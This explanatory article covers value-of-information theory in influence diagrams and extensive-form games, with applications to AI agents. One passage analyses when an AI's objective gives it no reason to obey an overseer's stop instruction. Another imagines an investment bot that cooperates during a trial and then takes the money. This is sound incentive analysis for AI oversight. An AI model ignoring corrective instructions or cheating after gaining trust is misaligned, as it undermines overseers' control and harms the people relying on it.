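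The proof therefore needs an info path that leaves a remembered decision against an incoming arrow, through a chance variable that its decision-maker saw. Assumption C guarantees that one exists. If the set in C contained or implied everything the first decision-maker saw, it would also imply his choice, and so it would contain everything the second decision-maker saw. No active path could then leave her rule, and C would fail. So the first decision-maker must have seen something outside the set, and this has to be a chance variable because the set contains all the other decisions.

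For the same reason, no other decision can be the middle of a chain or fork on the rest of the info path. So the random bits sent along that part come from chance variables, and nobody can agree on them in advance.

### One bit at a time

Another decision-maker can still intercept the information at a collider. Suppose demand in two markets is Q, and a research firm surveys one of the markets (X) and finds out whether demand there is high (W). The first manager sees X and W and sends a yes/no signal (D₁). The second manager sees X and the signal, but not W, and makes a statement about demand (D₂). The path that should make X valuable to the second manager is X → W ← Q → U.

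The construction for a single decision would make Q a random bit, set W to X ⊕ Q, and set U to 1 if D₂ equals Q. But the first manager can work out Q from X and W and send it to the second manager, who then copies his signal and does not need X.

Carey and colleagues solve this by making the signal too small. Q now holds one bit for each market, W is the bit for the market X, and the payoff is 1 if the second manager names a market and correctly states whether demand there is high. If she sees X, she can name that market, repeat the signal and always earn 1. If she doesn't, one bit isn't enough to tell her both the market and its demand. The two managers can average at most 0.75 in that case, so X is worth 0.25 to her. They reach 0.75 if, for example, he always sends W and she always names the home market and repeats the signal. She is then right whenever the survey was at home and half the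 time when it was abroad.

This construction reveals a bit by its position, an idea from the 2022 proof. In that proof, any further colliders on the info path held whole strings. Here, every collider reveals a single bit, so no decision-maker who sees one learns much. The info path has random strings Q₀, Q₁, Q₂ and so on. Q₀ has *k* bits, and each later string has one bit for every possible value of the string before it, so Q₁ has 2ᵏ bits. With *k* = 1, the lengths are 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. Each collider reveals the bit of the next string at the position given in binary by the previous string. The decision-maker should report Q₀ and all the revealed bits.

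The utility depends directly only on the last string, so it can't be used to check each step of the report. It is 1 if the report would be correct for some choice of the earlier strings, so a false report can succeed by luck. Suppose Q₀ = 0, Q₁ = 01 and Q₂ = 0100, with positions counted from the left, starting at 0.

1. The first collider shows the bit of Q₁ at position 0, which is 0.
2. Q₁ is 01, which is binary for 1, so the second collider shows the bit of Q₂ at position 1, which is 1.
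3. The true report is 0, 0, 1.
4. The false report 1, 1, 1 also earns the payoff, because it would be correct if Q₀ were 1 and the other strings were the same.

But a decision-maker who sees 0, 0, 1 can't be sure that these are the hidden strings. She would have seen the same three bits if Q₁ had been 00 and Q₂ had been 1000. In that case the report 1, 1, 1 fails, because it requires Q₁ to be 01 or 11, and Q₂ has a 0 at both of those positions. Carey and colleagues prove that for every false report, some values of the hidden strings produce the same observations and make the report fail. All values of the strings are possible, so only a true report earns the payoff with certainty.

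### Too little room for the message

The proof still has to show that a decision-maker who doesn't see X can't get the same message some other way. It does this by making the message long. A chance variable at the start of the control path draws *k* random bits, which travel through X to D and on to U. Let *b* be the largest number of observations any decision has, and *c* the largest number of paths in the construction that pass through one node. D's observations other than X each carry at most *c* bits, so together they take at most 2 to the power *bc* values.

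If the next node after D on the control path is a chance variable, every optimal policy must pass on the message exactly, so D has to take 2ᵏ different values. A deterministic rule can't produce more different choices than it has different inputs, so when *k* is larger than *bc*, D needs to observe X. Randomising can't help, since it never beats the best deterministic policy.

This argument isn't enough if the next node is another decision, because the next decision-maker may see X herself. Suppose the first manager knows whether demand is high in each of eight markets, and the board asks about one of them, X. The second manager also reads the question, but she learns about demand only from the first manager's report. The report has room for four bits, three to name a market and one to record whether demand there is high.

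If he reads the question, he can report on the market the board asks about, and she always answers correctly. If he doesn't, his report has to let her answer a question about any of the eight markets. Demand can follow 2⁸ = 256 patterns, and the report can take only 2⁴ = 16 forms, so at least two patterns lead to the same report. Those patterns differ in at least one market. When the board asks about that market, she gives the same answer in both cases and is wrong in one of them.

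In general, the string has 2ᵏ bits, and the choice at D can carry at most *k* + *c*. The rule at D can also respond differently for each combination of the other observations. Even so, two strings must lead to the same choice in every case if

$$2^k > (k+c)\,2^{bc}.$$

This is true whenever *k* is large enough, because the left side doubles each time *k* increases by one. It also makes *k* larger than *bc*, as the simpler case requires. Carey and colleagues use the condition 2ᵏ > (*k* + *c*)*bc*, which is too weak for either count. With *b* = *c* = 4, it allows *k* = 8, although the three observations other than X could carry twelve bits. Nothing else in the proof limits *k*, so a larger value repairs the argument without changing the theorem.

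### Smuggling the observation past the model

The theorem shows that if the first condition of Lee and Bareinboim's test fails, in the sense of C, for every link in a graph, then every link can have value. The test's other conditions require an order of the variables in which each decision comes after its observations and before anything it affects, and in which the observations that decision-makers keep are independent of the removed ones that come earlier. Every graph without cycles has an order that meets the first of these requirements, so the difficulty is finding one that also meets the second.

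Carey and colleagues prove that when no order works for X, the graph contains an info path from X and a control path from a decision that end at the same node. If that node is another observation rather than U, they can repeat the step from there until the paths reach U. But they could not always turn these paths into a model in which X has value. In a soluble graph, no other decision-maker observes the middle of an info path, but when decision-makers forget, one of them may observe it and pass on what she sees.

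Two graphs illustrate this. In terms of the managers, X is the market that the board asks about, at home or abroad, and Q is demand in both. The first manager sees X and Q and sends D₁, a signal. An archive keeps C, a copy of the question. The second manager sees X, the signal and the archive copy, and writes D₂, a report that names a market and states whether demand there is high. U depends on Q, C and D₂, and the graph also has an arrow D₁ → C. Assumption C of the theorem fails for X → D₂ because Q and the archive copy together block every path from X to U.

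If the model follows the theorem's construction, the first manager has to pass on the revealed bit of Q. He also has to pass on X, because the control path for the other info path starts with him. The second manager can then read X from the first manager's signal and doesn't need to see the question.

In this graph, hiding X solves the problem. Carey and colleagues limit the signal to one bit and make the archive copy wrong 1% of the time. The managers earn 10 if the statement about demand is true and another 1 if the report names the market in the archive copy.

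| What the second manager does | Payment for a true statement | Payment for matching the archive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the question and names that market | 10 | 0.99 | 10.99 |
| Doesn't see it and names the market in the archive | 9.95 | 1 | 10.95 |
| Doesn't see it and always names the home market | 10 | 0.5 | 10.5 |

In the second row, the archive gives the wrong market 1% of the time, and her statement is then true only half the time, which loses 0.05 on average. In the third row, the first manager always signals demand at home. The best total without X is 10.95, so X is worth 0.04. But if a true statement paid 2 or less, she would do at least as well by always naming the market in the archive, and X would be worth nothing.

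The other graph adds two decisions, D₃ and D₄, which the second manager also observes. In the intended model, they copy the value from the archive and pass it on to U, so the extra 1 now depends on whether the report names the same market as D₄. One might expect X to keep its small value. But with the two markets coded as 0 and 1, the decision-makers can use this policy instead:

1. The first manager signals the bit of Q for the market X.
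2. D₃ is X ⊕ X, which is always 0.
3. D₄ is D₃ ⊕ X, which equals X.
4. The second manager works out X as D₃ ⊕ D₄, names that market and repeats the signal.

Her statement is always true, and the market she names always matches D₄, so they earn 11, the maximum payoff in the model, even though she never looks at the question. Carey's Oxford thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), has a chapter on the same results, but its payoff formula compares the named market with D₃ instead of D₄. This policy would earn 10.5 under that formula, so the formula seems to be a misprint.

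Adding noise worked for the archive copy because the copy is a chance variable, whose behavior is set by the model. The model can't add noise to a decision. It can limit the number of options, but D₃ and D₄ each need at least two to pass on the archive's value, and two are enough to pass on X too.

### What remains open

X has zero value in this model, but a more cleverly constructed model with the second graph might give it value. Carey and colleagues don't know of one, and they think a solution will need new ideas. Finding such models for all graphs of this kind would be a large step towards proving Lee and Bareinboim's test complete. A proof that X is worthless in every model with this graph would show that the test is incomplete, because the test doesn't rule X out. Until the question is settled, an analyst whose graph has a link like this has to keep it or calculate its value from the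 actual probabilities and payoffs.

No result published up to October 2026 appears to have settled the question. In June 2026, Bareinboim and colleagues still presented the test as a sufficient condition for discarding observations and did not claim that it finds all the worthless ones.

They also define a stricter property than the one in the 2024 theorem. A scope is minimal under optimality if there is a single compatible model in which every smaller scope has a lower best payoff. The theorem provides a separate model for each link. An analyst can merge these models into one when there is a single decision, but it isn't clear that this is safe when several decision-makers forget different things. Each choice would have a separate part for each model, and the part for one model could be used to pass on information relevant to another.

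## What the test says about AI agents, and what it cannot say

An analyst can also draw the influence diagram of an AI system, with its training objective as U, and use the test to find out which information the system has a reason to use or seek.

### Learning from a human's suggestions

Van Merwijk and colleagues apply the test to a supervision problem that Smitha Milli and colleagues described in 2017. At each step *i*, a human suggests an action, Xᵢ, and the AI sees it before choosing its own action, Dᵢ. The AI's action affects the next state of the world, Sᵢ₊₁. The next reward, Uᵢ₊₁, depends on that state and on what the human wants, Θ, which the AI doesn't know. The human's way of choosing suggestions is fixed, so each suggestion is a chance variable that depends on Θ and the current state.

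The path Xᵢ ← Θ → Uᵢ₊₁ is active given Dᵢ, so every suggestion is requisite and the minimal reduction is the whole graph. Van Merwijk and colleagues conclude that each suggestion can have value, which agrees with the earlier claim by Milli's group that the AI can learn about its reward from the human's orders. For example, a human might want tea or coffee with equal probability and suggest the one she wants. If the AI's reward is 1 for bringing that drink and 0 otherwise, each suggestion is worth 0.5 to an AI that sees only the current one.

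The 2022 theorem covers only soluble graphs, and this graph isn't soluble if the state carries over from one step to the next. The AI's earlier actions then affect its rewards after it has forgotten taking them, like the breeder's forgotten injections. The conclusion is still correct, because the drinks example is a compatible model in which the suggestions have value.

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an early form of the assistance game, the human also acts on the world. This adds an arrow Xᵢ → Sᵢ₊₁, where Xᵢ is now her action. The path through Θ remains active, so the AI can still gain by watching her.

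The two problems differ once the AI knows Θ and sees the current state. In the supervision problem, these two variables block every path from the suggestion to the rewards, so the AI has an optimal policy that ignores the human. In the cooperative problem, the path Xᵢ → Sᵢ₊₁ → Uᵢ₊₁ remains active, so seeing the human's action can still help. If a human and an AI are carrying a table together, the AI needs to see which end the human has picked up, even if it knows where she wants the table.

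### Predicting a student's grade

Everitt and colleagues describe a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. D is the predicted grade and U is its accuracy. In this imagined population, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects her education, and her education affects her grade. Gender affects none of these. The model's inputs include each applicant's gender and high school, but not her race. To test race, the analyst first adds a link from race to D.

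| Variable | Path to accuracy | What blocks it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school | High school → education → grade → accuracy | Nothing | Not ruled out |
| Gender | Gender → D ← high school → education → grade → accuracy | High school | Worthless |
| Race | Race → high school → education → grade → accuracy | High school | Worthless |

Knowing a student's race doesn't help the model, but its predictions can still be unfair. If a student's race had been different, they might have gone to a different school and received a different prediction. Everitt and colleagues call a decision counterfactually unfair if changing a sensitive attribute would change the decision. They prove that every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. Race can have one here because the path from race through high school to D survives the reduction, but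 gender can't because it has no remaining path to D.

They suggest taking the high school away from the model, which removes the response incentive. But race can then have value, because nothing blocks its path to accuracy. Suppose there are two equally large racial groups and two schools. At one school 90% of students get good grades, and at the other 10% do. 80% of one group and 20% of the other attend the better school. A model given the school is right 90% of the time, and race would add nothing. A model given neither is right half the time, and learning race would raise this to 74%. A designer who removes the school therefore has to check whether the remaining inputs, such as an address, allow the model to infer race.

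### When an AI can ignore an instruction

According to Carey and colleagues, some optimal policy ignores a human overseer's corrective instruction if no directed path from the instruction to the AI's decision runs through a material observation. The AI may still obey, since another optimal policy may follow the instruction, but the AI's objective gives it no reason to do so.

Suppose an AI gets 10 for finishing a task and 0 for stopping, and the overseer tells it to stop one time in ten. The graph is I → X → D → U, where I is the overseer's instruction, X is the message the AI receives, D is its decision and U is its score. X is non-requisite, and the AI does best by always finishing. The designer can add an arrow I → U by subtracting a penalty if the AI carries on after an instruction to stop. X is then requisite, but a penalty below 10 doesn't change the AI's behavior, because finishing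 still scores higher than stopping. With a penalty of 30, an AI that can't see the message averages 7 by always finishing, while one that can see it averages 9, so the message is worth 2.

The claim needs a correction if the overseer sends the instruction through two channels, such as a button and an email. Neither channel is material, because the AI can lose one and still get the instruction from the other. But with the penalty of 30, an AI that ignores both earns 7 instead of 9, so no optimal policy ignores the instruction. The claim is correct if the analyst instead looks for a directed path in the minimal reduction, which keeps both channels. Everitt and colleagues do this in their theorem on response incentives.

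### Where the utility arrows come from

All these results depend on which variables have arrows into U. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues discuss two imaginary universities, based on a well-known study of admissions at Berkeley. Both see which department an applicant has chosen. The first wants the right number of students in each department, while the second secretly wants to favour one gender. At the first university, department choice blocks the path from gender to U, so observing gender has no value. At the second, gender has its own arrow into U, so observing it can have value, and the university may use department choice to guess an applicant's gender. The universities differ only in their objectives, which an outsider may not know.

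The designers of an AI system can usually read the arrows off the objective they wrote. It is less clear how to draw them for a person's values. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, proposes a rule based on cause and effect. He defines the value of *a* given *b* as what *a* adds once *b* is in place:

$$u(a \mid b) = u(a,b) - u(b).$$

The rule is that, given a variable's direct effects, its value doesn't depend on any other variable except its causes. This mirrors the usual rule for probabilities, where a variable is independent of everything that isn't downstream of it, given its direct causes. The analyst gives a utility node to each variable that matters in itself and draws arrows into that node from the variable and its direct effects. The total utility is the sum of these nodes.

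In Vassend's example, a doctor decides whether to give an antibiotic, D, which can relieve symptoms and cause an adverse reaction. A risk factor, X, makes the reaction more likely. The symptoms and the reaction affect the length of the hospital stay, and all three affect the patient's welfare. X has no arrow into any utility node, because it matters only through the reaction. Observing X can still be valuable, since the path from X through the reaction to a utility is active given D. Suppose the antibiotic raises every patient's welfare by 10, but the 10% with the risk factor have a reaction that lowers it by 50. The average gain per patient is 5 if the doctor treats everyone, and 9 if the doctor first checks for the risk factor and treats only patients without it.

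The test is sound only for the graph the analyst draws, and the rule requires that graph to include every shared effect of any two of its variables. If the analyst forgets the adverse reaction, X has no path to any utility, and the test classifies an observation worth 4 per patient as worthless.

In his main argument for the rule, Vassend assumes that the value of an intervention depends only on its effects. He presents the rule as a standard for reasonable values, so it isn't evidence of what a trained system values. To apply the rule, an analyst also has to know the causal graph and which variables matter in themselves.

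### From the graph to the agent's behaviour

Even if every arrow is right, an observation that the test doesn't rule out may be worth nothing under the system's actual probabilities, like the 60% survey. Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that their results can't show which of two incentives is stronger. A "worthless" result is more useful, because a designer can rely on it to exclude an incentive before she trains anything. She still has to calculate the value of whatever the test doesn't rule out.

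The answer can also depend on how the analyst divides the world into nodes. If she draws gender and high school as a single node, the application form, the test returns "not ruled out" for the whole form. Only after she splits the node does the test show that gender is worthless. Van Merwijk and colleagues' result on homomorphisms implies that a coarse graph may hide a worthless part but won't make a valuable part look worthless.

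This guarantee doesn't cover merging decisions that lack each other's information. In the coin game where the first player sees the coin and the second only hears his call, merging the players gives one decision-maker who sees the coin. The merged graph has no link between the players, so it no longer shows that the call is worth 0.5. An analyst who draws several copies of an AI system as one decision could overlook the value of messages between them in the same way.

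The graph may also be wrong, and a single missing arrow can change the test's result for an observation from "not ruled out" to "worthless". In 2014, a player showed that a certain sequence of moves in *Super Mario World* makes the game run arbitrary code, an effect for which few designers would have drawn an arrow. Everitt and colleagues reply that many of the arrows follow from the designers' own choices, and that the test is simple enough to repeat on several plausible graphs. They also note that incentives often depend as much on what the agent believes as on the facts. An analyst who wants to predict behaviour should therefore draw the world as the system represents it, which may be harder to find out.

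The definition of the value of information leaves out the time, money or effort it takes to observe something, such as by asking a person, calling a tool or reading a long document. The value is still the most utility a decision-maker would give up to make the observation. In the example with two schools, a university that gains 1 from each correct prediction would give up at most 0.24 per applicant to learn race. The analyst can also include this loss in the graph by adding an earlier decision about whether to observe and a utility node for the loss. The test covers only what the AI observes, not what it would like a human to see, as when the assistant hid software versions from its user.

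Finally, the agent may not be optimal. Everitt and colleagues concede that perfect rationality is almost always unrealistic, but argue that increasingly intelligent systems approach it as a limit, which makes it an important clue to what they strive for. Experiments are needed to find out how close current systems are to that limit.

### Experiments with trained agents

Experiments in 2025 and 2026 have compared how language models gather information with some standard of how they should. These experiments test the assumption that an agent seeks valuable information and uses it, not the graphical criterion itself.

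*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measured how well models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI did on the parts of a task, then checked whether they used these abilities in the whole task. Most models didn't fully use them in some tasks, especially when they had to gather information, so a model that fails to gather information may still be able to do it.

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, had language models play a version of Battleship in which one player asks questions about the board and another answers them. Compared with 42 human players, many of the models asked uninformative questions. The researchers added a procedure that samples possible boards and estimates how much each question would reveal. This raised the expected information from a question by up to 0.227 bits, reaching 94.2% of what was possible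 given noisy answers. It also made the answers up to 14.7 percentage points more accurate. But a bit of information about a ship's position can be worth a lot or nothing, so the gain in bits doesn't measure how much more valuable the questions became.

In *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026), the model qwen-plus chose which tools to pay for in 67 tasks. In two versions of the experiment, its choices were sufficient only 39% and 31% of the time. Its average payoffs were 0.024 and −0.121, compared with 0.400 and 0.331 for the paper's own rule for when to stop acquiring tools. The experiment used only one prompt and no tuning, so it shows that qwen-plus bought too little in this setup, not that language models generally do.

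Training may help AI agents judge when an observation is worth making. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) presents pairs of transcripts from a model before and after training on games with known solutions. In one game, both versions found the best option, worth 93.29, within the first few of 14 inspections. The untrained model made all 14 inspections, which cost 134, and ended with −40.71. The trained one stopped after eight, which cost 27, and ended with 66.29. In another game, the untrained model stocked a shelf too early and couldn't afford the best item later, while the trained one examined all eight items before planning. Training made the model look less in one game and more in the other, in line with the value of information in each. These pairs are illustrations, not averages over many games.

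Ask2Decide, the benchmark in *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), is the closest match to the definition of value. An agent receives a request and incomplete records, and has to submit a plan. A simulated operator knows the missing facts and answers questions about specific objects. Because each task is an optimisation problem, a program can calculate exactly how much worse the plan could be if a given fact stays unknown. Some tasks have a second version in which the hidden fact makes no difference to the plan, so the researchers can tell whether an agent asks because the answer matters or asks about everything. They also compare each agent's plans with those it makes when given all the facts, which helps to show whether a bad plan comes from asking the wrong questions or from poor planning.

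## How large the value of information can be, 2025 and 2026

A designer who can't rule out that an observation would help may want to know how much it could be worth before she settles the payoffs. Until she does, the difference between the best expected payoffs with and without the observation has no upper limit, because it grows in proportion to the payoffs. Ratip Emin Berker, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and colleagues therefore use the ratio of these two expected payoffs.

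The coin game's ratio of 2 stays the same if every payoff is multiplied by the same positive number, but it changes if the same amount is added to every payoff. If a correct call earns 10 and a wrong one 9, the ratio falls to 10/9.5, or about 1.05, while the difference is still 0.5. Negative payoffs could make the ratio meaningless, so Berker and colleagues allow only payoffs of zero or more. To use their measure on the product launch, an analyst would first have to add 60 to every payoff. The company then expects 80 without information and 110 with perfect information, so the ratio is 1.375 and the difference is still 30.

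The ratio is 1 exactly when the difference is zero, so an observation that is worthless by one measure is worthless by the other. The two measures can still rank observations differently. An observation that raises the expected payoff from 1 to 5 has a higher ratio than one that raises it from 50 to 60, but a smaller difference. Someone deciding how much to pay for an observation needs the difference.

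### What a perfect memory adds

Berker and colleagues work with decision trees, in which the decision-maker chooses the branch at some points and chance determines it at others. An information set is a group of decision points that she can't tell apart, so she has to follow the same rule at all of them. New information splits an information set into smaller ones.

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* defines the value of recall, for given payoffs, as the ratio of a player's average payoff with perfect memory to her average payoff without it. Her information sets are split only as much as perfect memory requires. In one example, a forgetful player averages 2/3. With perfect memory she would average 3/2, so the value of recall is (3/2)/(2/3) = 2.25. If she also saw a random event that she had never observed, she would have perfect information and average 2, and the ratio would be 3.

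In a single-player game, memory can raise the best payoff for only two reasons. One is absentmindedness, where the player reaches the same information set twice on one path. Suppose Lenny has to choose left, left, right, right to earn 1, and his memory is wiped after every choice. His best strategy is to toss a coin each time, which succeeds with probability 1/16, so perfect memory multiplies his expected payoff by 16. There is also a general bound for games without chance events. If the player randomises at each repeated information set in the proportions that the best ending requires, and reaches that ending with probability α, then the value of recall is at most 1/α.

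The other reason is chance. Suppose a die with *n* sides lands, and Dory sees it and has to name the number twice. By the second time, she has forgotten it. With a perfect memory she always earns 1, and without it she earns 1/*n* on average, so the value of recall is *n*. Berker and colleagues prove a bound for such cases with a short argument:

1. Take the best deterministic strategy for a player with a perfect memory. Because of chance, it can lead to several endings. Let β be the largest number of endings that any such strategy can lead to.
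2. At least one of these endings contributes 1/β or more of the expected payoff.
3. A forgetful player can aim for that ending alone, by always making the choices on the path to it. So she gets at least 1/β of the payoff.

Without chance events or absentmindedness, a forgetful player can reach the best ending for certain, so the value of recall is 1. When both are present, the value of recall is at most the largest β/α.

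For the pig breeder, the bound is far from the actual ratio. Her payoffs are never negative, since even a sick pig sells for enough to cover three injections. Full records add about 2 kroner to the 727 she gets without them, so the value of recall is about 1.003. But the problem has seven yes/no chance events (the pig's health in four months and three test results), so β is 2⁷ = 128.

All this assumes that nobody else reacts to the player's memory. In another of their examples, Alice decides whether to trust an investment bot with her money after a free trial. If the bot cooperates throughout, it earns 2 and she earns 1. If it cooperates in the trial and then takes the money, it earns 3 and she earns nothing. If it cheats during the trial, it earns nothing. A bot that can't remember whether the trial is over does best by always cooperating, so Alice trusts it. A bot with a perfect memory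 would cheat after the trial, so Alice doesn't trust it, the bot earns nothing, and its value of recall is 0.

### Conflict graphs

The payoffs are often the least certain part of a problem. For example, a privacy rule may fix what an organisation can remember long before anyone knows which decisions the records would have affected. *What You Earn from What You Learn*, from October 2026, therefore defines the value of information as the largest ratio over all non-negative payoffs, so a small value guarantees that the information can't help much, whatever the payoffs turn out to be. The paper excludes absentmindedness.

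The largest ratio can be determined from a family of undirected graphs, which are unrelated to influence diagrams. For each deterministic plan available with the extra information, the nodes of the conflict graph are the endings the plan can lead to. Two endings are linked if the paths to them pass through the same original information set but need different actions there. Without the extra information, no single deterministic strategy can make both endings possible.

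The simplest example is the used-car market that the economist George Akerlof described in 1970. A buyer can't tell whether a car is good or a lemon, so she has to make the same choice in both cases. An inspection lets her buy a good car and decline a lemon. These two endings require different actions at the same information set, so the conflict graph has two nodes and one link.

The ratio depends on how hard it is to keep linked nodes apart, which the graph's fractional chromatic number measures. Suppose each node needs a room for one hour in total, which can be split into pieces, and linked nodes can't use the room at the same time. The fractional chromatic number is the shortest time, in hours, that the room must be open. If each node instead had to use one unbroken hour starting on the hour, that time would be the ordinary chromatic number, the fewest colours needed to give linked nodes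 different colours. The buyer's two endings can't share the room, so they need an hour each and the fractional chromatic number is 2.

Berker and colleagues prove that the largest ratio is the largest fractional chromatic number of any plan's conflict graph:

$$\max_{\text{payoffs}}\;\frac{\text{best expected payoff with the information}}{\text{best expected payoff without it}}\;=\;\max_{\hat\pi}\;\chi_f(G_{\hat\pi}),$$

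where π̂ is a plan that uses the information, G_π̂ is its conflict graph and χ_f is the fractional chromatic number. The proof connects the room to the decision:

1. If several endings have no links between them, they need the same action wherever their paths share an information set. So one strategy without the information allows for all of them.
2. Take the shortest schedule for the room, lasting χ_f hours, and pick a moment in it at random. Play the strategy that allows for all the endings in the room at that moment. Each ending has its turn with probability 1/χ_f, so a decision-maker without the information can always get at least 1/χ_f of the informed payoff.
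3. For some payoffs she can't do better. By a standard result in linear programming, one can give the endings weights so that no set without links holds more than 1/χ_f of the total. The payoffs are these weights divided by the probabilities of the endings.

For the car, the payoffs in step 3 are 1 for buying a good car, 1 for declining a lemon and 0 otherwise. An inspection raises the expected payoff from 0.5 to 1. If nine cars in ten were good, a payoff of 9 for declining a lemon would give the same ratio, 1.8/0.9 = 2. The conflict graph doesn't depend on the probabilities, so the largest ratio doesn't either, as long as no probability is zero.

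The theorem also gives the exact limit for the breeder, which is 4 rather than 128. She needs no records in the first month, and if she tosses a fair coin in each of the next two, her choices match those of a breeder with full records a quarter of the time, so she gets at least a quarter of the payoff. To reach the limit, suppose she is paid only if she injects in the second month exactly when the first test was positive, and in the third month exactly when the second test was positive. Suppose also that the payoffs are scaled so that all eight possible combinations of test results count equally. She always succeeds with records, but without them any deterministic rules succeed for only two of the eight combinations.

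### A ring of five

The value of recall need not be a whole number. Berker and colleagues show this with a ring of five nodes, each linked to its two neighbours. The nodes can represent five equally common types of case that a clerk handles. Each pair of neighbouring types shares a form with one yes/no question, and the two types need opposite answers. So every case needs two forms, and a wrong answer on either one spoils the case. The clerk learns the type at the start but has forgotten it by the time he fills in the forms.

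With a perfect memory, the decision-maker handles every case correctly. Without it, he has to give a fixed answer on each form, which is wrong for one of the two types that use it, so he can't handle both types in any neighbouring pair. A ring of five has at most two types that aren't neighbours, so the best he can do is two cases out of five. The ratio of his success rates with and without memory is therefore 5/2.

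The room schedule gives the same number. The pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 4, 3 and 5, 4 and 1, and 5 and 2 can each share the room for half an hour. Every type then gets an hour in total, and the room is open for two and a half hours. An ordinary colouring of the ring needs three colours.

The same construction, with one form for every link, works for any graph, so for every graph there is a decision problem whose value of recall is the graph's fractional chromatic number.

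### Why perfect information gives whole numbers

If the decision-maker forgets nothing, the largest ratio for perfect information is always a whole number. A ring of five can't occur, because two histories that differ in what she has seen or done never end up in the same information set later. This leaves only two ways in which a conflict graph can grow:

- At one information set, the plan takes different actions at different points. Every ending after one action then conflicts with every ending after the other, so the room has to be open for the sum of the two times.
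- After the same action, chance leads to different information sets or to endings without further choices. Endings in different groups don't conflict, so the groups can use the room at the same time, and it has to be open only for the longest of their times.

The result is a whole number, because a single ending needs one hour and the calculation uses only sums and maxima. It equals the size of the largest group of endings in which every two conflict. Berker and colleagues also show that it is at most a third of the number of endings in the tree, rounded up. The car problem has four endings, so its limit is 2, and its result is also 2.

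For a single plan this number is easy to calculate, but there can be exponentially many plans. Deciding whether the largest ratio reaches a given threshold is NP-complete. It is in NP because a good plan serves as a proof that someone can check quickly. To show that it is as hard as any problem in NP, Berker and colleagues start from a known hard problem, which is to choose sites for *k* clinics so that as many villages as possible have one nearby. They turn it into a game:

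1. Chance draws a village, and the player picks one of the *k* clinics without seeing which village it is.
2. Chance draws a site near the village. The player sees the site and names a village.

The construction uses the best set of sites and pays the player only if she picks the clinic assigned to the village, the site drawn at random is that clinic's, and she names the right village. With suitable payoffs, every village within reach of a clinic adds 1 to the expected payoff of a player who sees the village. A player who doesn't see it must choose one clinic and one village to name, so she gets 1. The ratio of these payoffs is the number of villages that the clinics can reach, and Berker and colleagues prove that no other payoffs give a higher ratio. They credit OpenAI's GPT 5.5 Pro with finding the construction. It also implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 1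 − 1/e, about 63%, of the true value unless P = NP.

The problem is manageable if every information set is small. An algorithm can work from the last information sets back to the first, using the rules for sums and maxima. At each set, it tries every way of assigning actions to the points, including leaving some points out. With two actions, a set of three points has (1 + 2)³ = 27 such assignments, and a set of 20 points has about 3.5 billion. The running time grows exponentially with the size of the largest set, but if the sets stay below a fixed size, it grows polynomially with the size of the tree.

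### Why memory is harder to value

The value of recall is at least as hard to compute as the value of perfect information, because a fact that a player never learns can be turned into one that she learns and then forgets. To do this, one adds a point before each decision where she learns exactly where she is in the game, has only one option, and immediately forgets what she learned. Her best payoff doesn't change, but a perfect memory would now give her perfect information. The 2025 paper therefore warns that the distinction between recall and information can be unclear.

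Deciding whether the value of recall reaches a given size is harder than any problem in NP, unless a widely believed assumption in complexity theory is false. When a player forgets, the conflict graph of a plan can be any graph, and no fast way is known to confirm that an arbitrary graph has a large fractional chromatic number, so a good plan is no longer a proof that someone can check quickly. The problem is to decide whether there is a plan, with payoffs, such that every strategy of the forgetful player earns at most a given fraction of what the plan earns. Problems of this form, which concern whether some choice makes every reply fail, make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes with NP on the first level. Berker and colleagues prove that the value of recall problem is complete for the second level, meaning that it is as hard as any problem there.

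The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether some setting of one group of variables in a logical formula makes the formula true for every setting of another group. It converts the formula into a graph with optional links, and three colours are enough to colour this graph only if the formula fails. The plan specifies which optional links to include, which corresponds to setting the first group of variables.

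Unless P = NP, there is also no polynomial-time algorithm that guarantees an estimate within a factor of roughly the square root of the number of endings. In practice, solvers for NP problems, such as those for logical formulas, can search for the value of perfect information, but they can't handle the value of recall directly. The 2025 paper proved that computing the value of recall remains NP-hard when the payoffs are fixed.

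### What a tree shows and a graph hides

A tree can limit the ratio because it specifies how many values each variable has, which an influence diagram doesn't. Replacing the coin in the guessing game with an *n*-sided die leaves the graph unchanged but makes the ratio *n*. The same change works for the models in the completeness proof for one decision, so for a single decision the arrows alone either fix the ratio at 1 or allow it to be arbitrarily large. The order of decisions in a tree can also differ from branch to branch.

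A decision graph shows what the payoff depends on. But the 2026 measure allows a separate payoff for every ending, so the payoff can depend on anything that happened along the way, even a survey result that matters only as evidence. If the analyst considers only payoffs that fit the graph, the limits on the value of information can be much lower.

| Observation | Largest ratio if payoffs fit the graph | Largest ratio over all payoffs in the tree |
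|---|---|---|
| A friend's tip about which of two lottery tickets to buy | 1 | 2 |
| A survey that is right 60% of the time | 1.2 | 2 |
| A survey that is right 80% of the time | 1.6 | 2 |
| The state of the market | 2 | 2 |

In the tree, the 80% survey reaches a ratio of 2 if the company is paid for following it, whether or not the market is good. In the graph, the payoff depends only on the market and the launch decision. In either state of the market, a company that follows the survey makes any given choice at most 80% of the time, and a company that tosses a coin makes it half the time, so the ratio can't exceed 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The breeder's limit of 4 likewise depends on payments for matching old test results. In her graph, the payoff depends only on her injections and the pig's health at the sale, so the limit may be lower.

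Even when every information set is small, Berker and colleagues' algorithm requires the whole tree, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. The test for requisite observations needs only the arrows of the diagram.
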